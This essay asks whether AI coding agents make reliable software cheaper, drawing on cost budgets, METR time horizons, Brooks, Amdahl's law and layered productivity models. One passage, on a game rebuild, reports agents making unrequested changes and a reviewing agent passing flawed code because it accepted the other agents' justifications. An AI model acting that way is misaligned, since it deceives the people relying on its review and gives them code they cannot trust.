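# Will AI-written code make good software cheaper, or move value into AI components and the code that connects them?

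## What software costs to make, and the two ways AI enters it

Software is the programs, data and documentation that make a computer do a particular job, such as keeping a calendar or collecting a country's taxes. Programmers write the programs as source code, text in a programming language that other programs translate into machine instructions. For most of the industry's history, people typed nearly all source code, but AI systems now write much of the world's new code. How much this lowers the cost of software depends on how much of the cost came from writing code, and on what else people must do before others can rely on a program.

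### How people produce software

The IEEE Computer Society's *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, a standard reference for the profession, divides software engineering practice into fifteen areas. Coding is part of one of them, construction, which also includes debugging and some of the testing. The number of areas doesn't measure cost, but it gives an idea of how much work software takes besides coding.

Work on a program starts with requirements, which means finding out what the users need and writing it down. Errors at this stage are expensive because one requirement leads to many design decisions, and each of those leads to many decisions in the code, which may need their own tests. A mistake that nobody catches early can force people to redo all of it. The IEEE Computer Society names two common problems: needs that nobody told the engineers about, and wording that can be read in more than one way. A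 client who asks for a bill "every month" may mean on the first of the month or thirty days after the last bill, and code that follows the wrong reading is defective even if it has no other errors.

During design, engineers divide the program into parts and decide what data each part takes in and outputs. Programmers then write the parts and connect them to one another and to outside code. Most teams use libraries, which are ready-made code for common jobs, written by companies or volunteers. A flaw in a library can become a flaw in the team's own product.

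Teams keep their code in a version-control system, which records every change. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual routine. A programmer groups related edits into a commit, a recorded change that the team can reverse. When a piece of work is complete, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues inspect, send back or merge into the main program. From time to time the team packages the result as a release, a numbered version for users. The paper treats this work as a sequence from lines of code through files, commits, pull requests and projects to releases. Each stage builds on the output of the one before and adds further effort in review, coordination and design.

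Tests accompany most of these steps. A unit test checks one part alone, an integration test checks that the parts work together, and a regression test checks that a change hasn't broken what used to work. After release, somebody has to install the program on servers, configure it, watch it for faults, add capacity as use grows, and restore service when it fails. Engineers now write code to do much of this work, a practice called infrastructure as code.

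Maintenance continues for as long as anyone uses the program. IEEE Computer Society cites surveys in which over 80% of maintenance went into enhancing and adapting software rather than repairing it. A new operating system version, tax rule or customer request can require a change, and each change goes through requirements, design, coding, review and testing again. A significant part of the effort goes into working out what the existing code does.

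US federal agencies spend over $100 billion a year on information technology and report that about 80% of it goes to operating and maintaining existing systems, according to *Information Technology* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office. That figure covers hardware as well as software, and some government systems are very old. Of the eleven that the auditors judged most in need of modernization, the oldest was 60 years old. The figure is therefore a poor guide to upkeep's share of the cost of an ordinary program, but it shows how large that share can become.

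### Unit cost and quality

For most goods, unit cost is the cost of making one more, which for software is close to zero. *Digital Economics*, Goldfarb and Tucker's 2019 survey of the field, puts the cost of replicating a digital good at zero. The money goes into producing the first copy and maintaining it. If that comes to $100,000 over a program's life, the cost per customer is $100,000 with one customer and $10 with ten thousand, so it can fall without anyone getting better at making software.

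Unit cost here therefore means the lifetime cost of one working software function at a stated level of reliability. A function is a job the program does for its users, such as sending a correct bill. The definition includes reliability because anyone can make a program cheaper by letting it fail more often.

Quality needs the same care. The international standard on the subject, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), lists nine characteristics of a good product, among them efficiency, compatibility with other products and safety. Three of the nine bear most directly on lifetime cost:

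- Reliability is the degree to which a system "performs specified functions under specified conditions for a specified period of time", in the wording of arc42's *ISO/IEC 25010*, a public summary of the standard.
- Security is the degree to which a system protects information, so that people and other systems get only the access that suits their authorization.
- Ease of change, which the standard calls maintainability, is how readily engineers can correct, improve or adapt the program.

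A short demonstration reveals little about any of them. *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from Australia's Gradient Institute, compares writing code to drafting a paragraph, and building software to publishing and maintaining a public service that thousands of people depend on. A prototype can look finished in a meeting and still be insecure, or incomprehensible to anyone who did not write it. A team that writes code quickly and leaves it hard to change also creates work for later, which programmers call technical debt.

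### One program and its budget

In an invented example, a small firm sells an invoicing service that takes in a shop's orders, works out the tax, bills each customer and reminds late payers. The firm's reliability target is at most one wrong or missing bill in 10,000.

The tax calculator is a component, a part with a defined job and interface that a programmer can write and test largely on its own. The interface is the agreed form of what goes in and what comes out. Here, an amount and a country go in, and a tax figure comes out. The routine that lays out the bill as a printable page is another component.

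Structural code is everything that holds the components together. In the invoicing service, it includes the data model, which defines what a customer record contains, and the interfaces to the shop's order system and to the bank. It also includes the configuration for each country, the scripts that build the program and install it on servers, and the monitoring that alerts an engineer when bills stop going out. Glue code is the part of structural code that passes data between components and converts it between formats. For example, if the order system records prices in cents and the tax calculator works in dollars, a line of glue code has to divide by 100. Without that line, every customer would get a bill a hundred times too large, and both components could still pass their own tests.

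Over its life, the service takes 1,000 hours of work at $100 an hour. Both the service and its budget are hypothetical.

| Work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 100 | $10,000 |
| Writing components | 300 | $30,000 |
| Structural code | 100 | $10,000 |
| Review and testing | 200 | $20,000 |
| Maintenance and operation | 300 | $30,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | $100,000 |

Real programs differ widely. A script that someone runs once and deletes costs almost nothing to maintain, while maintenance may be nearly the whole cost of a decades-old tax system. The cost lines also overlap somewhat. Maintenance includes coding, so a tool that speeds up coding can save maintenance hours too.

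### AI as a tool and AI as a part of the product

The firm can use AI to write the tax calculator. The finished calculator is ordinary code. It uses no AI, costs almost nothing to run, and returns the same tax for the same amount every time.

The firm can also build an AI component into the service, a trained model that does part of the product's work while the product runs. For example, if some shops forward their customers' orders as plain emails, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text) can read each email and pick out the items and quantities. Copying the program is still free, but each run of the model has an inference cost, which is the price of the computing it uses. If each email costs 2 cents, an invented figure, a million emails cost $20,000, as much as the whole line for review and testing.

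A language model may also return different answers to the same input. The firm then needs more structural code around the model, such as a check that the quantities are plausible and a way to pass doubtful orders to a person. The firm may well use an AI tool to write that code, in which case AI enters the product in both ways.

Code-writing tools have gone through three generations since 2022. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or rejects each suggestion. GitHub, the main website where teams store and share code, launched the first widely adopted tool of this kind, Copilot, in June 2022.

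A coding agent works on a whole task, editing files, running tests, reading the errors and revising its work. Supervised agents spread from early 2025, in products such as Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. With these agents, the programmer describes the task, follows the agent's progress, approves its changes and is responsible for fitting them into the program.

Unsupervised agents work without anyone watching. In May 2025 GitHub introduced one to which a programmer assigns a written task, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts a computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits and tests it, and submits a draft pull request. A person normally still decides whether to merge it. Demirer and colleagues point out that the boundary between supervised and unsupervised work has blurred, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. The difference is mostly in how large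 the task is and how closely the programmer follows it.

Agents have improved quickly. Gradient Institute reports that the best models could fix about a third of a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects in mid-2024, and roughly 95% two years later. Those problems were clearly described, however, and a vague request inside a large, undocumented system is harder.

Researchers disagree about how much of the budget AI can affect. In Demirer and colleagues' model, autocomplete helps only with lines of code. Supervised agents also produce whole files and give some help with commits and pull requests, and unsupervised agents produce everything up to the pull request. People still make the decisions about projects and releases. Bhati (2026), in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, sketches a wider role, in which agents draft the specification, propose and criticize designs,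 generate tests, sort incoming bugs and write the fixes, while people state the aim, choose among designs and approve what goes live. Bhati describes an emerging way of working, but does not measure how many firms have adopted it or what it saves them. If it becomes the norm, AI will affect every line of the invoicing budget.

Agents also bring costs of their own. Established methods of estimating software costs, El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, argues, treat cost as a matter of human labor and have no place for an agent's bill. El-Ramly proposes adding up three things:

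total cost = model use + human oversight + infrastructure

Suppliers charge for model use by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes. When a reviewer rejects an agent's work, the firm pays for the tokens of the next attempt and for the reviewer's time. If reviewers reject 30% of the outputs and each rejection takes 1.5 further attempts on average, token use rises by a factor of 1 + 0.30 × 1.5, or 1.45. Such estimates are rough, because repeated runs of the same task can differ up to thirtyfold in token use, and El-Ramly has yet to test this cost model on real projects. They are still useful, because an agent that writes the invoicing service's components reduces the 300-hour line but adds a token bill and may add hours to review.

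### The question

Does AI lower the lifetime cost of a unit of working software function if reliability, security and ease of change stay the same? If so, who keeps the savings? The second question is about value, meaning the part of customers' spending that each supplier keeps. If the firm's costs fall, the savings could go to the shops through a lower price, to the firm as profit, or to the company whose model reads the emails.

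Some people argue that good software is becoming much cheaper because agents are taking over testing, review and maintenance as well as coding. Skeptics reply that most of the cost remains even if code is cheap, because people must still decide what to build, check that it works and keep it running. Others expect value to move to AI components, the code that connects them and the companies that supply the AI.

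## The case that good software is becoming much cheaper

People who expect much cheaper software usually base their case on the cost of writing code. Software researcher Geoffrey Litt, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025), argues that the industry grew up assuming code is expensive, so it made sense for one company to develop a program and sell copies to everybody. "If code becomes 100x cheaper, the choices no longer make sense!" Litt writes. More firms would build what they now buy, and people would own tools they can alter instead of renting identical ones. Others who take the hundredfold figure seriously expect many new companies and much better software, whatever happens to programmers' jobs.

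Kent Beck, who created the Extreme Programming method, calls the trend "programming deflation". In ordinary deflation, people put off buying because they expect prices to fall, and the economy suffers. Software buyers could likewise wait for better tools, but Beck thinks many won't, because the fall in cost comes from real gains in productivity, and trying out an idea has become so cheap that there is little reason to wait. Programmers can also use the better tools to make still better ones.

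Neither Litt nor Beck measures how much costs have fallen. Litt supposes a hundredfold drop, and Beck assumes that costs are falling. Beck also expects most of the cheap code to be terrible, and the gap between it and carefully made software to widen. This supports the claim that code is getting cheaper, but showing that good software is too would take more evidence.

### Where the 90% figure comes from

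In December 2025 Martin Alderson, who has written software professionally for nearly twenty years, estimated the savings in *Has the cost of building software just dropped 90%*. One hypothetical example is an internal company tool whose data model is already partly done. Alderson writes that a small team used to spend about a month setting up the build scripts, writing the core services and pages, and adding tests, and that the project takes a week with a coding agent. In a later example, an agency quotes $50,000 to turn a spreadsheet into an application, and a good developer with AI tools does it for $5,000.

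The 90% is the difference between those two quotes, and both are hypothetical. Going from a month to a week saves only about 75% of the time. The two figures are consistent if the team also shrinks, which Alderson thinks it does, since fewer people need fewer meetings and handoffs. Going from three people working for four weeks to one person working for one week cuts the work from twelve person-weeks to one, a saving of 92%. This is plausible for a tool of that kind, but it covers only the cost of getting a first version to users. Alderson also says the thinking takes about as long as before.

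In the invoicing service example, which uses an invented lifetime budget of $100,000, the savings depend heavily on which costs fall. The totals below exclude what the firm pays for the agents and keep requirements and design at $10,000.

| Work that becomes 90% cheaper | Lifetime cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Writing components | $73,000 | 27% |
| Components, structural code, review and testing | $46,000 | 54% |
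| All of these, plus maintenance and operation | $19,000 | 81% |

So the strongest form of this view has to be about much more than coding. It rests on four claims:

- Agents take over whole tasks, where autocomplete only sped up the typing.
- The tasks they can finish keep getting longer.
- The price of a given level of AI ability keeps falling, so the bill for agents doesn't eat up the savings.
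- The same agents make tests, restructuring, documentation and security checks cheaper, so a team can afford more quality for the same money.

### How long a task an agent can finish

The usual measure of task length is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that an agent is expected to complete with a given probability. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours is expected to complete half of the tasks that take an expert 27 hours, though the agent itself may take much more or less time.

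Researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then run each model about eight times on every task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. They then fit a curve that relates success to the logarithm of the human time. It has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time an expert needs, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how fast that chance falls as tasks get longer.

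*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold a year. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Another year at that pace would bring them to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, which is close to the invoicing firm's 300 hours of component writing.

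The growth rate of AI time horizons seems more reliable than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth thus required little improvement in ability, but this can't explain gains far beyond half an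 hour.

### What a 50% success rate is worth

A 50% success rate is too low for work such as accounting, and a model with a long horizon at 50% can have a much shorter one at higher reliability. In February 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. Fitting the formula above to those two points, I get a 90% horizon of about 14 minutes.

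Whether this matters depends on the cost of finding out which attempts failed. If attempts succeed independently of one another with probability p, the average cost of a finished task is:

(cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

If a 27-hour task would cost $2,700 in an engineer's time, and an agent's attempt costs $50 and succeeds half the time, the firm pays for two attempts on average. With a free automatic check, the task costs $100. If an engineer needs four hours to check each attempt, it costs $900, and if each check takes thirteen hours, it costs $2,700 and the firm saves nothing. So a 50% success rate can be very useful to someone who needs reliable work, as long as checking is cheap and catches the errors before they end up in the product.

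In practice, attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's results on a set of problems in analyzing compiled programs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of them on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, whereas four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. The newer GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so a better model has nearly closed that gap for this kind of work.

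Everyday work is also messier than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons at 80% success, estimated from the models' benchmark scores, with what OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' figures come from AI research tasks, which may be harder to hand over than an invoicing service, but a gap that large is a good reason not to assume that the 27-hour horizon applies to ordinary projects. Horizons also vary by type of work. In January, METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks where the model must use a computer by looking at the screen, which is how people test much of the software they use.

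### Rebuilt games and cloned office programs

The most striking examples for this view came in autumn 2026 from hobbyists who decompile video games. Companies normally sell a game as machine code and keep the source code private. Decompilation means working backward from the machine code to source code that people can read and change. In the strictest version, matching decompilation, the new source code must compile into a byte-for-byte copy of the original file. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported that, according to the administrator of decomp.dev, a website that tracked such projects, a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. On October 15 the administrator announced that the site was closing, because people with AI could now do the work so easily that the community had broken down.

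TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) lists GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo among the games whose decompilation projects reached major milestones within a few weeks. It attributes this partly to AI, but also to more mature tools for taking programs apart and to the five or six years that volunteers had already put into many of the projects. AI agents often finished the last part of the work, where such projects used to stall, so they account for only part of the saving.

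*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes how Heumann and a few collaborators spent three months rebuilding a popular shooter with AI agents. They began with three agents writing code and a fourth reviewing it. After a month the agents had covered about 80% of the game, which started, showed its menu and loaded maps. The code was very readable but, in Heumann's words, "semantically wrong". The agents had invented logic in some places, dropped it in others, and replaced simple memory lookups with far slower ones. The reviewing agent let much of this through, partly because it accepted the other agents' comments justifying their changes.

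Heumann concluded that the group had never defined what "correct" meant. The agents needed an automatic pass-or-fail check that compared each rebuilt function with the original. When Tom's Hardware published *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the functions in the 2009 game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 matched the original byte for byte.

In the same weeks, the developer Brandon Thomas, who had already used Claude to write free versions of several Adobe programs, did the same for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. According to TechSpot's *The developer who cloned Photoshop using AI* (2026), the Excel clone has 89% of the original's menu commands and about 98% of its worksheet functions. Yet by the project's own rating, it is only about 50% "ready for real work", and the PowerPoint clone about 55%. All three Office clones are early test versions. The gap between Excel's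 two scores, for functions and readiness, gives some idea of how much work is left once the features exist. Koebler adds that the legality of such clones is unclear, which could create costs for anyone who relies on them.

### Software without an answer key

With a pass-or-fail check, an agent can keep retrying a task for hours without taking up anyone's time. Such checks also help developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is much easier when a computer can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is hard to verify.

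Much ordinary software work can be checked against existing results. A bank that replaces an old program can run both versions on the same transactions and compare the results. The invoicing firm can test a new tax calculator against thousands of past bills. The makers of a clone can compare it with the original. They also spend less on working out requirements, since Microsoft, for example, has already spent decades learning what people want from a spreadsheet.

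New software has no original to match. The team can write tests from the requirements, but if it has misread the client's "every month", the code can pass every test and still send bills on the wrong day. Asking the agent to write the tests doesn't solve this, because it may misread the request the same way in both the tests and the code. Some evidence also suggests that models are worse at designing checks than at passing them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems for its November update, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation of AI is harder than writing a test for a tax calculator, so the result is more relevant to ambiguous products than to routine ones. The argument for much cheaper software is therefore strongest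 for replacements, conversions and well-specified components, and weaker where people are still working out what they want.

### Making quality cheaper

Programmers have long skipped tests and documentation because they take time. If agents can write both for a few dollars, teams have much less reason to skip them. Alderson reports that Claude Code wrote more than 300 tests for a fairly complex internal tool in a few hours, where a developer would have needed days. A test can simply record what the code does now, including its errors, so the number of tests doesn't measure their quality. Still, a large set of even mediocre tests will catch many later changes that break something.

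Refactoring, or improving the structure of code without changing what it does, may suit agents even better, because the new code can be checked against the old. Agents can also explain unfamiliar code, which helps with maintenance. Alderson has used them on programs more than three years old whose original developers had all left, and found it much easier to understand the code and locate the bugs. This is evidence against the common complaint that agents are only good for starting new projects, though it is one programmer's experience.

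In *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, Allen Pike gives a fuller account of a small company that did this systematically. Over a year, he and a co-founder automated one bottleneck after another. When agents broke things, the founders added tests and guardrails. When pull requests piled up, they automated the mechanical parts of review, and when checking the user interface became the slow step, they had the agents attach demonstration videos. Eventually the agents fixed small faults and conflicts between changes by themselves. Quality work got faster, but the bill reached $10,000 a week, which at $100 an hour would pay for two and a half full-time engineers.

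The argument is weakest on security. An agent can search a whole program for known kinds of flaws, which few small firms could afford to have a specialist do. But Alderson, Beck and Pike offer no measurements of how secure the finished software is, and a flaw that nobody has looked for won't show up in a demonstration or an ordinary test.

### A prototype is not a product

Skeptics reply that these examples are mostly prototypes. Paul Ford, co-founder of the software company Aboard, wrote in February 2026 about doing "hundreds of thousands of dollars worth of work" at weekends with a $200-a-month subscription. Slashdot's *Has the AI Disruption Arrived* quotes him admitting that the results might fail a company's quality test. One Slashdot reader asked how anyone would verify that an AI-written health dashboard doesn't show patients' data to the wrong people. The administrator of decomp.dev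 complained of "half-baked" versions of games that opportunists rushed out while others were still working carefully.

The best answer to this objection is that turning a prototype into a product is also a series of tasks, and agents are getting better at many of them. Heumann's shooter was a misleading prototype after one month and much closer to the original after three. Starting again is also cheaper. Willison (2026), writing about small automations that depend on undocumented interfaces, says that the prospect of maintaining code or throwing it away is less of a burden when the code costs so little. That is convincing for a script, but less so for an invoicing service with years of customer records, where a rewrite has to preserve every balance and every shop's settings. Even Alderson, who is among the most confident, wants a person to watch the agent and says that leaving it alone ends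 in "a total mess". The objection therefore still holds for work that needs a person's judgment, and the amount of such work varies greatly between products.

### Bigger programs for the same money

Another objection is that earlier savings did not shrink software budgets to match. Compilers, which translate readable code into machine instructions, spared programmers from writing those instructions by hand. Open-source software removed many license fees, and Alderson remembers when a commercial database cost five or six figures a year. But programmers took on more ambitious projects, and in Alderson's view they also made their work needlessly complicated, so costs have hardly fallen in recent years. Some Slashdot readers compared agents to Visual Basic, a Microsoft product that let amateurs assemble simple programs in the 1990s. One of them thought Visual Basic had made software cheaper,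 though still not cheap.

Most of this is compatible with a falling unit cost. If the invoicing firm keeps spending $100,000 but gets five times as many working functions at the same reliability, each function costs 80% less, even though the accounts show no saving. People may well buy more software if it gets cheaper. Agents can also do at least some of the writing, testing and repair that compilers left to people.

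Needless complexity is a harder objection to answer. If a team uses its agents to add layers that customers never notice, it has more code to maintain, and each useful function costs as much as before. Agents make that mistake easier to make. In Heumann's project, they turned simple memory lookups into slow, elaborate ones without being asked.

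## The case that cheap code does not make cheap software

A careful team can avoid needless complexity, but many skeptics think that most of the complexity in software is necessary and that no tool for writing code can remove it. The classic version of this argument is Frederick Brooks's *No Silver Bullet* (1986), in which he predicted that no single advance in technology or management would bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

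### Essential and accidental difficulty

Brooks divided the difficulties of making software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties are inherent in the software itself. A program consists of interlocking ideas about data, how the data relate and what should happen in each case, and somebody has to work these out in exact detail. Accidental difficulties, in Aristotle's sense of "not inherent", come from the tools of the day, such as having to express those ideas in a programming language. In the invoicing service, deciding how much tax to refund when a customer returns half an order is an essential difficulty, while remembering how a programming language rounds to the nearest cent is an accidental one.

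Testing includes the accidental work of checking that the code does what the programmer meant and the essential work of checking that the programmer meant the right thing. Brooks thought that coding errors were trivial compared with errors in the underlying ideas.

The essential difficulties have four sources. Software is complex because its parts differ and affect one another, so the work grows faster than the program. Ten parts can interact in 45 pairs, and twenty in 190. Software also has to conform to rules that other people made, often for no reason a programmer could work out. Each country has its own tax rules, and each bank its own file format. Successful programs keep changing because users find new purposes for them and laws and machines change. Finally, software is invisible, in that no single drawing shows a whole program, so programmers and clients can't spot contradictions the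 way an architect and a client can in a floor plan.

Brooks argued that most earlier gains came from removing accidental difficulties. Most observers estimated that programming languages that hide the details of the machine had raised productivity at least fivefold, but programmers can escape those details only once. Removing all accidental difficulties would make the work ten times faster if they took up nine tenths of the effort, but only twice as fast if they took up half. Brooks believed that working out the ideas already took most of the time.

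Brooks considered AI and dismissed it, because he thought the hard thing about software was "deciding what to say, not saying it". He also doubted that "automatic programming", in which a computer turns a description of a problem into a program, would ever work beyond narrow cases such as sorting. AI agents now do this for many kinds of software. His broader argument can still be right, because it concerns how much work remains once the code exists.

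Today's skeptics reason in much the same way. Chris Gregori argued in a January 2026 article, "Code is cheap now, software isn't", that a few working lines are a long way from a stable business system of the kind banks and insurers run for years. Jikeli (2026) takes up this point in *Code is Cheap, Software isn’t* and considers software finished only when it runs reliably and securely, people understand it, and they can keep changing it safely.

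*Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes executives who build a surprisingly polished app over a weekend and then ask why their engineers aren't ten times faster. Brooks's condition suggests that the engineers could be ten times faster only if at least nine tenths of their work were the kind that AI made easy for the executives.

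### Amdahl's law and the invoicing service

Computer designers have a formula for this kind of limit. Amdahl (1967) was arguing against the idea that faster computing required many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers carried out were housekeeping, which seemed to have to happen in sequence, so more processors wouldn't speed it up. Effort spent on the parallel part was wasted, Amdahl concluded, unless the sequential part sped up by nearly as much. The paper contains no equations, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law:

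overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets.

In the invoicing example, writing components takes 300 of the 1,000 hours, so p is 0.3. If that work took no time, 700 hours would remain. The lifetime cost would fall by 30%, from $100,000 to $70,000, and output per hour would rise to 1.43 times its original level. Making the work ten times faster would already raise output per hour to 1.37 times its original level, so going from ten times faster to instantaneous would add only about 4%.

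For a tenfold gain, p has to be at least 0.9, so in this budget AI has to speed up everything except requirements and design. Amdahl's law can't show whether AI will get that far, because p has to be measured. Someone who thinks agents will handle review and maintenance can use a higher p in the same formula and get a much larger gain. Amdahl also acknowledged that computer designers had overcome one bottleneck after another.

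The formula also assumes that the firm keeps making the same product. If components cost nothing, the firm may make products with more of them. For example, it could offer fifty layouts for a bill instead of one, at little extra cost in design or upkeep. The average cost of a function would then fall by more than 30%, though customers might not care much about the other forty-nine layouts.

### Weak links

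Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) traces it to Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, the result of a complicated process depends on its weakest part, however good the others are.

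This is especially true of reliability. Suppose each bill passes through ten parts of the invoicing service, and the firm can accept one bad bill in 10,000. If the parts are equally reliable, each can fail only about once in 100,000 bills. Making one part perfect, such as the tax calculator, would remove only a tenth of the failures.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In Jones's basic formula, making some tasks free multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), where s is those tasks' share of spending. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so free software would make the economy about 2% larger. For the invoicing firm's components, s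 is 0.3, so making them free would multiply output by 1.43, the same gain as under Amdahl's law.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that most US productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 came from moving machines into new tasks. By their estimate, 87% of that growth would not have happened if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. The history behind this estimate is shaky, because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses had automated in each year. But if the pattern holds for software, agents that take over review or operations will matter much more than agents that write code still faster.

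### How a gain in code reaches a release

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link idea to the six stages described in the first section, from lines of code to releases, which they call layers. Output at the first layer is simply the effort that goes into writing code. Each later layer combines what comes from below with further effort:

output = [α × (input from below)^ρ + (1 − α) × (effort)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

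- The input from below is the output of the previous layer, such as the commits that go into a pull request.
- Effort is the review, coordination and design work at this layer, whether a person or an AI system does it.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of the input from below.
- ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace the other.

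When σ is close to zero, more of one input is little use without more of the other, as with cars and drivers. Plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other when σ is above 1.

Now suppose AI multiplies the input from below by A, and effort stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old gives the pass-through formula:

gain in output = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

The symbol θ is the share of the sum inside the first formula's brackets that the input from below contributed before the change. A 1% increase in that input raises output by about θ percent.

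With σ = 0.25, which is Demirer and colleagues' estimate from GitHub data, and an illustrative θ of 0.5, ρ is −3. If the input from below triples, A^ρ is 1/27, and the sum in brackets is 0.5/27 + 0.5, or about 0.519. Raising that to the power of −1/3 gives 1.24, so the next layer's output rises by 24%. As the amount of code grows without limit, A^ρ approaches zero and the multiplier approaches 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, a gain of 26%. Tripling the code therefore brings nearly all of the possible gain.

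The result depends heavily on σ. These figures are for a single layer, with θ = 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if input from below triples | Output if input from below is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 times | 1.26 times |
| 0.5 | 1.50 times | 2.00 times |
| 0.75 | 1.65 times | 8.00 times |
| 1 | 1.73 times | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, the pass-through formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with θ in place of p and A in place of s. At σ = 0.25, it limits gains more tightly than Amdahl's law does. The table also shows that σ affects the ceiling much more than it affects the gain from a moderate improvement. If σ could be either 0.25 or 0.75, tripling the code still raises output by between 24% and 65%, but the effect of unlimited code is very uncertain.

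### Why it matters where a tool enters

A gain shrinks at every layer it passes through. With the same σ and θ, tripling the lines of code raises the number of files by 24%, commits by 10%, pull requests by 4%, projects by 2% and releases by 1%. Tripling pull requests raises releases by 10%, because the gain passes through only two more layers. A 20% increase in projects would raise releases by about 8%, far more than tripling the lines of code would.

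The losses are smaller if θ is 0.75, the value that best fits Demirer and colleagues' data. Tripling lines of code then raises releases by 9%, and tripling pull requests raises them by 30%. In both cases, the largest loss occurs at the first layer above the tool. This is typical when σ is below 1, because a fixed amount of effort soon limits what a large surplus of code can add.

Later generations of tools should therefore do more for finished software than autocomplete did, even if they produced no more code. Autocomplete works at the bottom layer, with five layers above it, while an unsupervised agent that submits whole pull requests has only two above it.

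Within a layer, AI can speed up a person's own work or produce the output itself for a person to check. In the second case, the useful output is the smaller of what the AI produces and what people can review. If an agent submits 50 pull requests a day and the firm's engineers can review eight, the firm gets eight. Doubling the agent's speed would not raise that number, but halving the time each review takes would raise it to 16. Clear explanations, small changes and good automated tests may therefore be worth more to this firm than a faster agent.

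A computer scientist who reviewed Demirer and colleagues' paper on the blog Muratbuffalo objects that software development is not a conveyor belt, and that one commit often changes fifty files. The reviewer still found the paper's model useful and translated its estimates into Amdahl's law. In that version, AI speeds up about 35% of the work, which limits the overall gain to 1.53 times. This limit depends on the 35% figure, which would rise if AI took on more of the later work.

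### When people or agents move to the bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues hold effort at the later layers fixed, because a model in which developers reallocate their time is too complicated to solve neatly. They call this a significant simplification, and it makes a large difference, because a programmer who no longer has to write code has more time for review.

Suppose half the hours go into writing code and half into review, with θ = 0.5 and σ = 0.25. If writing code no longer takes any time and review effort stays the same, output rises to 1.26 times its earlier level. If the programmer spends all the saved hours on review, review effort doubles and output rises to 2.52 times its earlier level. The invoicing firm's gain of 1.43 times also assumes that the 300 saved hours go into the remaining work. Where people can't switch to review, perhaps because only two engineers know the payment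 system well enough to approve changes to it, 1.26 is the closer estimate.

The ceiling of 1.26 limits only what more code can do by itself. It disappears if AI also does the later work. When AI triples both the input from below and the effort at the next layer, output triples, whatever the value of σ. If no layer needs a person any longer, the only limit left is the cost of running the AI.

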